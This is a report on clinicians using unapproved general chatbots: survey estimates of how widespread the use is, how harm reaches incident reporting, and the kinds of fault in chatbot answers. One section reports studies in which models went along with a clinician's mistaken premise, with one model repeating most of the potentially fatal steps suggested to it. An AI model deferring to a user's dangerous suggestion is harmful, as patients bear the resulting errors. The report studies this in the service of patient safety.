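# Reporting patient harm when clinicians use unapproved general chatbots

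## Unapproved chatbots in clinical work and what counts as an incident

A general chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company sells for any purpose and no regulator has authorised as a medical product. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists ask them clinical questions (about a dose, a list of possible diagnoses or the wording of a discharge letter), sometimes on a personal phone and without their employer's knowledge. Hospitals expect staff to report when care injures a patient, so someone can find the cause and prevent a repeat. A chatbot conversation on a doctor's own phone normally becomes part of that report only if the doctor mentions it.

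ECRI, a US non-profit that tests medical technology, ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first in its yearly hazard list, *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026*. In its tests, some language models recommended products, or ways of using them, that could have injured patients or staff. By contrast, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, cites a study with the clinic operator Penda Health in which an assistant built on its models reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in routine primary care. The two findings are compatible, since Penda's clinicians had a tool set up for their work and ECRI was warning about chatbots that people choose for themselves. Neither finding gives a rate of harm for unapproved use.

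### How a chatbot produces an answer

A general chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained by its developer on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment. The software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. If a warning to lower a dose has an 80% chance of appearing in the answer to a question, about one in five people who ask that question will get an answer without the warning, and that answer may read just as fluently. Answers also vary with the wording of the question, earlier messages in the conversation, any web search results and hidden instructions from the developer. Developers sometimes replace models too, so the same question asked in March and in June may go to different models.

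### Two senses of "unapproved"

The word "unapproved" can mean that an employer has not sanctioned a tool for its staff, or that a medical regulator has not authorised it. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between the two. Petersson and Holmén (2026), who analysed a survey of 357 physicians in Sweden, define "shadow AI" as medical professionals' use of unauthorised AI tools. They call the tools unauthorised because the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires AI tools for clinical purposes to first pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, and ChatGPT and similar tools have not passed one. By that definition, doctors in Sweden would still be unauthorised users even if their hospital bought them ChatGPT licences. A hospital's IT department is more likely to mean that a tool is not on its own list of permitted software.

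"Unapproved use" here means clinical work with an AI tool that the employer has not sanctioned. "Authorised" refers to the regulator's decision. The distinction matters because each decision opens a different reporting channel. An employer that has sanctioned a tool knows it is in use and can tell staff where to send complaints about it. Authorisation as a medical device makes the maker subject to device law, including its duties to report harm. Four cases show how the two decisions can differ.

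| Tool | Has the employer sanctioned it? | Has a regulator authorised it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on a doctor's personal account | No | No |
| A general chatbot under a hospital licence | Yes | No |
| OpenEvidence, without the hospital's knowledge | No | Its medical focus does not settle this |
| An AI device with regulatory clearance | Depends on the hospital | Yes, for its stated purpose |

A personal account is approved by neither the employer nor the regulator. A hospital licence removes the employer's objection but does not change the regulatory position. OpenAI sells hospitals ChatGPT for Healthcare, which lets them control who may use it and provides audit logs they can consult after an accident. OpenAI also offers these customers a Business Associate Agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires before an outside company handles patient data for a care provider. The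 agreement covers what happens to the data, not whether an answer about a dose is right, but it is easily mistaken for medical approval.

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature that rates the quality of that literature with GRADE, a standard framework for judging medical evidence. A doctor might reasonably trust OpenEvidence more than a general chatbot on a question about treatment. But if the hospital doesn't know the doctor uses it, the use is still unapproved, and the hospital is no better able to learn of a bad answer than if the doctor had asked ChatGPT.

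UpDoc is an example of an authorised device. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), its maker describes it as the first software cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in which a language model deals directly with patients. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, dates the clearance to 23 December 2025 and gives the device's purpose as insulin management in adults. The clearance covers only that purpose, so a question about opioids would fall outside it. Clearance also does not oblige any hospital to adopt the product, so a clinician could in principle use an authorised device without their employer's approval.

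Authorisation is also limited evidence that a device benefits patients. Shroff (2026) reported in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The rules for devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, are also unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

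In the United States, whether a product needs authorisation depends largely on its intended use. OpenAI states that its consumer health product is not for diagnosis or treatment. A student fellow and a law student dispute that disclaimer in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*.

### Consumer, clinician and hospital versions

The main developers all released health products during 2026, so "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in an incident report no longer identifies which product the clinician was using. These releases also made ECRI's remark that chatbots are not designed for healthcare out of date, at least for the versions now built for hospitals.

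Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes three OpenAI products for health use. The first is a consumer health feature inside ordinary ChatGPT, which became available to US users in July and can draw on their medical records and Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The second is ChatGPT for Healthcare, which hospitals buy through OpenAI's sales team. The third is a free version for individual professionals.

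That middle version doesn't fit well into either sense of "unapproved", because OpenAI built it for clinical work but a clinician's employer may know nothing about its use. According to the help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States can sign up on their own once an outside company has verified their licence, even if their hospital already pays for ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI designed the product for use at the time of care, including reviewing evidence and reasoning through possible diagnoses, but clinicians remain responsible for every care decision. They can also sign the privacy contract on their own in the settings menu. OpenAI tells them to keep patient data out unless that contract is in place and they have the authority to sign it, which a hospital employee may well lack.

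Clinicians can also switch between the new workspace and their existing one. A doctor who later says "I asked ChatGPT" could mean the ordinary chatbot, the clinicians' version or the hospital's own installation, and may not remember which one they used.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, divides its products differently. Its Claude for Healthcare serves care providers and insurers through an enterprise plan that complies with US privacy law. US subscribers to the personal Pro and Max plans can connect their own health records. The new connections to databases of diagnosis codes and insurance coverage rules are professional tools, but all subscribers can use them, including a nurse with a personal subscription. Anthropic's announcement describes no separate version for individual clinicians.

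Google came last, announcing a product for healthcare organisations on 10 November. In *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, Kurian (2026) argued that a general AI model is not enough for their needs. Tate (2026) reported the same day, in *Google turns Gemini towards medical paperwork*, that the product was still in preview.

These products are also starting to do more than answer questions. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes software that operates other programs by clicking and typing, for example to complete an insurer's authorisation form for a scan. Both the hospital version and the version for individual clinicians include it. A mistake by such an agent could enter a form or a record without anyone reading it first.

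OpenAI says many clinicians rely on their own tools because their organisations adopt AI too slowly. The company has an interest in that explanation because it sells AI tools, but Petersson and Holmén heard something similar from Swedish physicians, who said they used chatbots to make up for gaps in the systems their institutions gave them.

### Incidents, near misses and adverse events

Patient safety has its own vocabulary, older than chatbots, and definitions differ somewhat between countries. Four terms are enough to follow a possible harm.

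- A patient safety incident is an event in care that harmed a patient or could have done so. Example: a nurse gives a tablet to the wrong patient, who comes to no harm.
- A near miss is an incident that somebody catches before it reaches the patient. Example: a pharmacist notices a tenfold overdose on a prescription and stops it.
- An adverse event is harm to a patient that arises from care and not from the underlying illness. Example: a patient has a severe allergic reaction to an antibiotic.
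- Underreporting is the gap between the incidents that happen and those that a reporting system receives. Example: ten patients fall on a ward in a month and the system receives three reports.

An adverse event need not involve a mistake. The antibiotic may have been the right choice for a patient with no known allergy.

None of these definitions depends on the tool the clinician used. If a doctor consults an unapproved chatbot, gets a sound answer and treats the patient well, no patient safety incident has occurred. The doctor may have broken hospital policy, and privacy law too if the question contained the patient's details, but other procedures deal with those breaches. If the answer is wrong and the doctor follows it, there is an incident even if the patient is unharmed. If the answer is sound but the patient suffers a known side effect of the treatment, that is an adverse event to which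 the chatbot did not contribute.

A chatbot's wrong answer that the doctor spots and ignores can count as a near miss under the definition, because the error could have harmed a patient and somebody caught it. But hardly anyone would file a report when one colleague misremembers a dose in conversation and another corrects it, and doctors may well treat a chatbot's error the same way. Reporting these discarded answers would show how often a chatbot is wrong, which can't be learned from injuries alone.

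### An invented case, and the stages from question to correction

In this invented case, a doctor on a night shift is looking after a patient who takes 20 mg of morphine by mouth every four hours and has developed severe itching. The doctor decides to switch to hydromorphone, a stronger opioid, and asks a general chatbot on a personal phone for the equivalent dose. The chatbot applies a common conversion ratio of five to one and answers 4 mg every four hours.

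The arithmetic is right, but the answer omits the reduction prescribers usually make when they switch opioids. They cut the calculated dose by a quarter to a half, because a body used to one opioid is only partly used to another. Here that would have meant 2 to 3 mg, but the doctor prescribes 4 mg. Towards morning a nurse finds the patient hard to wake and breathing slowly. The team gives naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, and the patient recovers. The staff record a medication error in the chart but don't mention the chatbot.

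This is a patient safety incident and an adverse event. It is also unapproved use, since the hospital had not sanctioned the chatbot. Between the doctor's question and any lesson from it lie eight stages:

1. Question: the doctor types in a drug, a dose and a request, and decides how much to say about the patient.
2. Answer: the chatbot returns 4 mg, with no mention of a reduction.
3. Clinical decision: the doctor accepts the figure and prescribes it.
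4. Patient outcome: the patient is over-sedated and recovers.
5. Detection: the nurse notices the sedation, and the team traces it to the dose. Finding out that a chatbot supplied the dose is a separate discovery, and in this case nobody makes it.
6. Report: a member of staff may send an account of the event to the hospital's reporting system or to an outside body.
7. Investigation: somebody works out why the patient received too much.
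8. Correction: the hospital, the developer or both change something so that the error is less likely to recur.

The information needed for the last two stages is initially held in separate places. The hospital has the prescription and the record of the patient's night. The chatbot conversation is on the doctor's phone and perhaps on the developer's servers, where nothing shows that it led to an injury. An investigator working from the chart would think the doctor forgot to reduce an opioid dose, and might sensibly recommend training or a conversion table on the ward. The developer would have no reason to look at the conversation, and the next doctor to ask the same question could get the same answer.

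## How many clinicians use unapproved chatbots, and for what

How often a case like the morphine overdose could occur depends first on how many clinicians ask about patients' problems using tools their employer has not approved. Published figures range from about 10% to 92%, mostly because some researchers asked about unapproved tools, some about chatbots and some about AI of any kind.

### Asking directly about unapproved tools

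Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference software to hospitals, commissioned a survey that asked staff directly about unapproved use. The polling firm CITE Research ran it online in December 2025 with 518 full-time staff at US hospitals and health systems, of whom 256 were providers (clinicians who treat patients) and 262 were administrators. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, 40% had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work but not used it, and a further 17% had used one. The company did not publish the response rate or the exact wording of the question.

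Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 15% of providers and 19% of administrators had used such tools. The provider figure represents about 38 of 256 people. Even if CITE Research had chosen those 256 providers at random, the margin of error would run from roughly 11% to 19%.

The figure most relevant to patient harm is also the least clear. Wolters Kluwer (2026) wrote in its press release that one in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. Fierce Healthcare took this to mean one in ten of all respondents, or about 52 people. That is the natural reading, but it could also mean one in ten of the providers (26 people) or one in ten of those who had used an unauthorised tool (nine people). The company doesn't define direct patient care either, so one clinician might count a letter to a patient, while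 another might leave out a quick question about a dose.

### Surveys of chatbot use in clinical work

Researchers in the UK surveyed general practitioners (GPs) about generative AI in two successive years. In the first survey, from February 2024 and now dated, 20% of 1,006 GPs had used tools such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI in clinical practice (Kharko, Locher and colleagues, 2025, *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*). The GPs came from Doctors.net.uk, a professional network. Of the 2,775 who received an email invitation, 19% completed the survey, compared with 4% of the 11,192 who saw only a notice on the network's home page.

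In *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) repeated the survey in January 2025 with a new sample of 1,005 GPs, and the share rose to 25%. They asked whether GPs had ever purposely used generative AI to assist with any aspect of clinical practice, so a single letter drafted a year earlier counted as much as daily questions about drugs. The 94% participation rate covers only people who had already opened the survey, so it can't be compared with the 2024 rates of 19% and 4%, which were based on everyone invited.

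Of the 249 users in 2025, 176 had used ChatGPT, about 18% of all GPs who replied. Another 44 named Heidi Health, a product that writes notes from consultations, so the 25% does not measure chatbot use alone.

Blease and colleagues also found that 11% of GPs said their employer had encouraged the use of generative AI in the past year, while 3% said their employer had prohibited it. Most practices seem to have had no position. Blease and colleagues did not ask whether the GPs' practices had approved the specific tool they used. That question would have confused many of them, since 44% were partners or principals, who help run the practice and may have nobody above them to ask for approval.

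The 35 GPs who reported a ban were more likely to use the tools than GPs who did not. That group is too small to conclude that bans fail, and some practices may have issued a ban because they had found staff using ChatGPT.

The Royal College of GPs ran a larger survey of 2,108 family doctors, which the Nuffield Trust think tank analysed. Almost three in ten were using AI tools such as ChatGPT in consultations, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *30% of Doctors In UK Use AI Tools In Patient Consultations*. Consultations are a narrower setting than "any aspect of clinical practice", so the higher figure suggests real growth, unless many doctors were counting note-taking software that runs during the visit.

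Genetic counsellors, who explain inherited risks and test results to patients, use general chatbots at a similar rate. For *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, Daley, Griswold and colleagues (2026) emailed 1,065 counsellors in North America between October 2024 and April 2025, and 160 (15%) took part. Of these, 51 (32%) used general chatbots in their clinical work, about half of them at least once a week.

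The smallest survey had the highest response rate. For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues wrote to all 70 hospitalists at one large American teaching hospital in August and September 2025. Hospitalists are clinicians who look after patients admitted to hospital, and this group included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Fifty-four replied (77%), and 36 of them (67%) used AI in clinical work, although the hospital had not endorsed any AI tool.

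Most of them used literature-based products rather than general chatbots. Twenty-eight chose OpenEvidence, and two chose ClinicalKey AI, a similar product from the publisher Elsevier. Four chose ChatGPT, one chose Microsoft Copilot, and one chose Google Gemini. The form accepted only one platform per person, so a doctor who relied on OpenEvidence and sometimes used ChatGPT would be counted only as an OpenEvidence user. At least six respondents (11%) therefore used general chatbots.

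### Surveys that count any AI

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* (The ASCO Post) reports that 81% were using AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* (Fierce Healthcare) reports an average of 2.3 uses per physician, most commonly documentation and research summaries. Physicians could skip questions, so the number of respondents varies by topic. The published accounts give no response rate and don't distinguish a note-taking system bought by a hospital from a chatbot on a personal phone.

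The highest figures come from a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in 15 specialties across the United States, the UK, Canada, China, Germany, France and Italy. *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, from the market research company EMARKETER, reports that 92% used generative AI in clinical practice. ChatGPT was the most used tool at 83%, followed by Gemini at 50% and OpenEvidence at 36%. EMARKETER warns that the ChatGPT figure may include the versions made for clinicians. It does not say which organisation was behind the survey, how physicians were recruited, or whether the 83% refers to all physicians or only to those who use AI. If it refers only to those who use AI, the share of all physicians would be about 76%.

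### The figures side by side

The table sorts the results by what the researchers counted. A dash means that they published no figure of that kind.

| Survey | Any AI use | General chatbot use | Unapproved use | Unapproved use for a patient's care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharko and colleagues: UK GPs, February 2024 (history) | – | 20% | – | – |
| Daley and colleagues: genetic counsellors, October 2024 to April 2025 | – | 32% | – | – |
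| Blease and colleagues: UK GPs, January 2025 | 25% (generative AI) | 18% (ChatGPT) | – | – |
| Royal College of GPs, quoted by Slashdot: UK GPs | Almost 30% (in consultations) | – | – | – |
| Bagla and colleagues: US hospitalists, August to September 2025 | 67% | At least 11% | 67% (inferred) | 67% (inferred) |
| Wolters Kluwer: US providers and administrators, December 2025 | – | – | 17% (providers 15%) | About 10% |
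| AMA, reported by The ASCO Post: US physicians, January to February 2026 | 81% | – | – | – |
| EMARKETER: physicians in seven countries, March 2026 | 92% (generative AI) | 83% (ChatGPT) | – | – |

The two inferred figures are based on treating any AI use as unapproved where the hospital had endorsed no tool. Bagla and colleagues asked hospitalists at one such hospital whether they used AI in clinical work, not whether they had broken a rule. The share who said yes was more than four times the 15% of providers who told Wolters Kluwer's pollsters that they had used an unauthorised tool.

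### What clinicians use the tools for

The Swedish survey of 357 physicians mentioned earlier, *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, describes the purposes in most detail. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues collected the written answers between December 2023 and January 2024, so the survey's account of the tools is out of date. About 64% of those invited replied, and each respondent received the equivalent of $148. The table includes no percentage from this survey because only physicians who already used AI could take part and the researchers did not count how many used unapproved tools.

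The researchers asked physicians four open questions: how AI had changed their work, which functions could make that work easier, what had influenced their decision to use AI, and what stood in the way of its adoption. Physicians volunteered that they used AI tools, mainly ChatGPT, through personal accounts and on private devices. The researchers had not planned to study unapproved use, but they noticed it during their first reading of the answers and restarted the analysis. They found that physicians used these tools for four purposes.

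- Clinical work and decisions: physicians used ChatGPT as a colleague to discuss possible diagnoses with, particularly for rare conditions and puzzling symptoms. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results after removing identifying details.
- Administrative work: they turned specialist language into text that patients and relatives could follow. One used it to turn complex radiology reports into letters for patients.
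- Research and professional development: they looked for recent findings in their field.
- Technological interest and curiosity: they tested what the tools could do, and several wrote small programs of their own.

The first two purposes can affect a patient directly. A diagnosis that ChatGPT leaves out may delay treatment, and a simplified letter may omit a warning that was in the original report. The third can affect many patients later, if a doctor accepts a wrong summary of the research as settled.

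Later surveys measured how common some of these tasks were. Among the 249 British GPs who used generative AI in January 2025, 35% had used it to write up appointments, 27% to suggest possible diagnoses and 24% to suggest treatment options. Only about 7% of all the GPs who replied had used it for diagnoses, and about 6% for treatment options. Hospitalists who used AI were much more likely to use it for clinical questions. Of these 36 hospitalists, 31 used it to generate possible diagnoses and 31 to choose tests or treatment, but only 16 to produce material for patients. For any given task, most used it in fewer than a quarter of their encounters.

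Counsellors did the reverse. Daley and colleagues found that composing text was the most common clinical use of general chatbots, ahead of medical education.

Less is known about nurses' use, but some of it resembles the morphine case. In a 2026 survey described in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, 37% of nurses used AI to check drug interactions, 32% to communicate with patients who don't speak English, and 29% to draft shift handovers, discharge summaries or nursing notes. These figures cover AI in general, including tools that employers provide.

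In the December 2025 survey, almost half of those who had used an unapproved tool said they wanted a faster workflow, and one in three said that their employer offered no approved tool or that the approved one lacked a function they needed. Curiosity was the reason for 26% of the providers and 10% of the administrators, or about ten providers and five administrators. Those numbers are too small to support Wolters Kluwer's suggestion that providers tolerate more risk.

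Lack of approval deters some clinicians. Seven of the 18 hospitalists who used no AI said one reason was that the hospital had not endorsed a tool or made one available.

### Why the figures differ

Wording explains the largest differences between surveys. "Ever", "currently" and "in the past month" cover different periods, and "AI" covers far more products than "ChatGPT". Wolters Kluwer's report cites another survey in which 58% of frontline health staff had used generic, free AI tools for work at least once in the previous month, more than three times the 17% who reported using an unauthorised tool in Wolters Kluwer's own survey. Some of the 58% may have had permission, and others may not have thought of ChatGPT as unauthorised.

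Many clinicians could not say whether a tool is authorised. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, only 27% of doctors and nurses in 2026 knew of a published AI policy at their workplace. Of those, 51% were aware of policies that listed approved and unapproved tools, so only about 14% of clinicians knew that such a list existed. The rest would have to guess if asked whether they use unauthorised tools, and a clinician who has never heard of a ban will probably answer no.

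The results also depend on who replies, especially when the response rate is low. If none of the 905 genetic counsellors who ignored the email used general chatbots in clinical work, the true share would be 51 out of 1,065, or 5%. If all of them did, it would be 90%. For the hospitalists, the same two assumptions give 51% and 74%. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but they show how much more a 77% response rate narrows the possible range than a 15% one, even with a far smaller sample.

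People who use AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, found some sign of this in the January 2025 survey of GPs. Some 28% of those who wrote an optional comment had used generative AI in practice, compared with 19% of those who didn't. The effect on the survey's overall figure for AI use is probably smaller, because the questions were part of a regular monthly survey and all participants received a £7.50 voucher regardless of their interest in AI.

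By contrast, reluctance to admit rule-breaking may lower the reported figures, as ICT&health's *What happens to the data that doctors enter in ChatGPT?* suggests. Questions about colleagues offer a rough check because people can answer them without admitting their own use. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, about four in ten knew of a colleague who had used an unapproved tool, more than twice the share who admitted using one themselves. Blease and colleagues cite a similar gap from a November 2023 survey of 938 British public sector workers, in which 45% knew of colleagues who used generative AI and 22% reported using it. Neither gap proves that people concealed their use, because several people can know the same user.

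Sponsors' interests don't make survey answers false, but they influence which questions get asked and which results reach a headline. Wolters Kluwer sells an AI version of UpToDate, its clinical reference service, and promotes it at the end of its report on shadow AI. The company gains if hospital managers believe that unapproved tools are common and that buying an approved one is the remedy. Its press release rounded 17% up to "nearly 20%". EMARKETER wrote for drug company marketers, who have a reason to want physicians' AI habits to look important. Nobody can assume that upward bias from sponsors cancels out the respondents' reluctance.

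### The best available estimate

Wolters Kluwer's one in ten is the most useful figure for estimating how many clinicians could be involved in a case like the morphine overdose, because its pollsters asked about both lack of approval and a patient's care. The figure is better treated as a minimum than as a central estimate. Reluctance to admit unapproved use and ignorance of policy both lower it, and half of the sample were administrators, most of whom probably don't treat patients. The share can be much higher where a hospital has approved nothing, as it was among the hospitalists. Such a hospital could reasonably assume that at least one in ten of its clinicians, and possibly more than half, consult an unapproved tool about patients.

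The estimate for general chatbots alone is weaker. In one hospital, 11% of hospitalists named a general chatbot as their platform, which is close to Wolters Kluwer's figure, but that was only six people. The 83% who used ChatGPT in the seven-country survey include an unknown number with licensed or clinician versions. The newest survey with a date is from March 2026, before OpenAI opened its health feature to US consumers in July.

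The share of clinicians who use unapproved chatbots does not show how many patients are exposed. In a hospital with 1,000 clinicians, 10% means 100 users. If each asked about two patients a week, the hospital would have more than 10,000 such questions a year, and a few heavy users could change that total considerably. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes an American healthcare organisation that blocked a clinical AI tool after discovering that one physician, who would count as a single user in a survey, had entered information from more than 100 patient records.

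### Better ways to measure

The easiest improvement is to ask clinicians which product they last used, on whose account, for what task and when, rather than whether the tool is approved. Researchers could then compare the answers with the hospital's own list of approved tools. Clinicians would not have to guess the policy, and the results would distinguish ChatGPT on a personal account from ChatGPT under a hospital licence.

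Indirect questioning can make clinicians more willing to answer honestly. In one method, called randomised response, each clinician tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer yes whatever the truth, and on tails they answer truthfully, so a yes does not show that a particular clinician has used an unapproved tool. If *p* is the share who have used one, the expected share of yes answers is 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so 60% answering yes implies that *p* is 20%. But with 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

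A list experiment does not need a coin. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I worked a night shift last month", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a statement about using an unapproved chatbot for a patient. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of the second group have done so. This method also needs a large sample, because the harmless statements add random variation.

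Usage logs don't rely on self-report. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an approved assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documentation. No survey of unapproved tools describes how often people use them in comparable detail. A hospital could compare such logs with its network records, but neither would show chatbot use on a personal phone with a mobile connection.

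Interviews and document requests could supply information that logs leave out. The civil liberties network Liberties has a project on AI in European healthcare, led in its first stage by the independent expert Júlia Keserű. *Safe AI For Patients*, by Simon and Day, lists the project's methods as interviews, a literature review, freedom of information requests to bodies such as publicly funded hospitals, and requests for the personal data that institutions hold. The project is mainly about data protection, but the same requests could obtain hospitals' lists of approved tools, which researchers need to classify any clinician's answer. Interviews with a few dozen staff could show why someone with an approved tool on the ward computer still uses a phone instead, but they would not yield a percentage.

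## How a wrong answer reaches a patient

A wrong answer can injure a patient only if a clinician acts on it, and even then a later check may catch the mistake or the patient may tolerate it. The expected number of injuries in a year is the number of questions multiplied by the share that gets past each of these steps. This table uses invented percentages to show the calculation for a hospital whose staff ask unapproved chatbots 10,000 questions about patients each year.

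| Step | Assumed share | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians ask about patients | – | 10,000 |
| The answer has a serious fault | 5% | 500 |
| The clinician acts on it | 40% | 200 |
| No later check stops it | 25% | 50 |
| The patient is injured | 10% | 5 |

Here clinicians discard 300 of the 500 seriously wrong answers themselves, and pharmacists, nurses or prescribing software stop another 150. If staff reported every injury but no other errors, the hospital would learn of only five of the 500.

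The steps are not independent, because a plausible error is likely to get past all of them. In the invented morphine case, 4 mg of hydromorphone is an ordinary dose, so a nurse or software that checks for excessive doses would have had little reason to question it, whereas a tenfold error would have stood out. Researchers have measured the steps in the second and third rows under artificial conditions, but their studies offer little evidence on those in the last two.

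### Five kinds of fault

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing statements with no basis in fact. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that chatbots have invented body parts. A doctor would probably spot that, but a false statement about equipment is harder to recognise. When ECRI asked one chatbot whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, it answered that the position was appropriate. This electrode is a pad that carries current out of the body when a surgeon cuts tissue electrically, and poor contact over bone can concentrate the current and burn the skin.

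An answer can omit a warning, such as the dose reduction in the morphine case, and still be correct in everything it states. A clinician can notice the omission only if they already know what the answer should have contained, and a clinician who knew that might not have asked.

A sound general answer can be wrong for a particular patient when the chatbot lacks information about them. Nitrofurantoin, for example, is a common antibiotic for bladder infections but is unsuitable for many people with poor kidney function. A doctor who asks for a first-choice antibiotic without mentioning the patient's failing kidneys may well get nitrofurantoin as the answer. A chatbot on a personal phone can't access the hospital record, so it has only what the doctor types. Because of privacy rules, a cautious doctor may leave out clinically relevant details, such as the patient's age or a rare diagnosis, along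 with the name.

A chatbot may also go along with a mistaken premise in the question. Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first worked through a case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. One set of notes included the correct diagnosis, while the other left it out and proposed next steps an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous.

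The misleading notes reduced the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning had no measurable drop. Of the suggested steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78%, GPT-5 on high reasoning 26% and Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning 11%. A doctor who sees their own idea in the chatbot's list could easily mistake it for an independent second opinion.

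Making the clinician's uncertainty clear in the prompt is an easy partial remedy. It let GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recover the accuracy they had lost to the misleading notes while keeping the benefit of good notes.

Outdated guidance is the fifth fault. Suppose a hospital changes its first-choice antibiotic in June because local bacteria have become resistant to the old one. A model trained on text up to January may still recommend the old drug, and a web search won't find the new policy if it exists only on the hospital's internal network.

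*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on how much newer sources help. It tests an assistant for skin disease that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. The search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.0% on established exam-style questions, and from 77.1% to 80.5% on case reports published after the model's training ended. Llama 4 gained 1.4 percentage points on the first set and 10.9 on the second. Some of the difference may be due to format, because the exam-style questions were multiple choice and the new cases required free-text answers.

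### The classification by Hose and colleagues

*Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, by Hose, Handley and colleagues, classifies errors by whether they occur at the AI system's input or output stage, with specific error types under each. The researchers tried the classification on two applications. Chatbots' answers to 27 medical queries from patients contained 45 errors, of which 42% were omissions and about a quarter had high clinical significance. Note-taking software's drafts from 11 simulated patient visits contained 66 errors, of which 83% were omissions and none had high clinical significance.

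The classification has only these two stages, so it ends at the text the AI produces. It leaves out much of what happens when a clinician uses that text to decide a patient's care. For the morphine case, it would record an omission at the output stage. It has no stage for the doctor's decision to accept the figure, the lack of a second check before the dose, or the nurse who noticed the sedation.

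A related weakness of rating clinical significance is that no single rating of an error holds for every user. The missing warning wouldn't affect a palliative care specialist who reduces the dose by habit, but it could by itself lead a tired junior doctor to give a patient an overdose.

Adding a third stage, on how the clinician used the answer, would fill most of the gap. An investigator would record whether the clinician noticed the fault, whether they changed the answer before acting on it, and who, if anyone, caught the error later. Those entries correspond to the third and fourth rows of the table above, for which hospitals have almost no figures.

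### How often the advice could do serious harm

The most detailed severity ratings come from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since updated with tests from May and June 2026. It uses 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, rewritten so that nobody could identify the patients. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1, meaning that taking the action could do severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

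Wu and colleagues scored the advice of 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature. A doctor who followed the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did better as a group than the leading general models.

A doctor who asks only one chatbot won't know whether another would give different advice. In one case, two models gave conflicting advice about a woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a cancer drug given by infusion, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

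The percentages are not rates for everyday use. The questions were hard enough for a doctor to want a specialist's opinion, and the automated grader often marked an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model.

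*IatroBench* (2026) supports the finding about omissions with scores for six models from April 2026. The lowest average score for harm by omission (0.79, Claude Opus) was higher than the highest for harmful advice (0.61, Mistral Large). GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for harmful advice. A Claude Opus model did the scoring, so Claude Opus's favourable result should be treated with some caution. Even so, a hospital that asks staff to report only "false information from AI" would probably miss most of the serious faults.

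### ECRI's tests and its ranking

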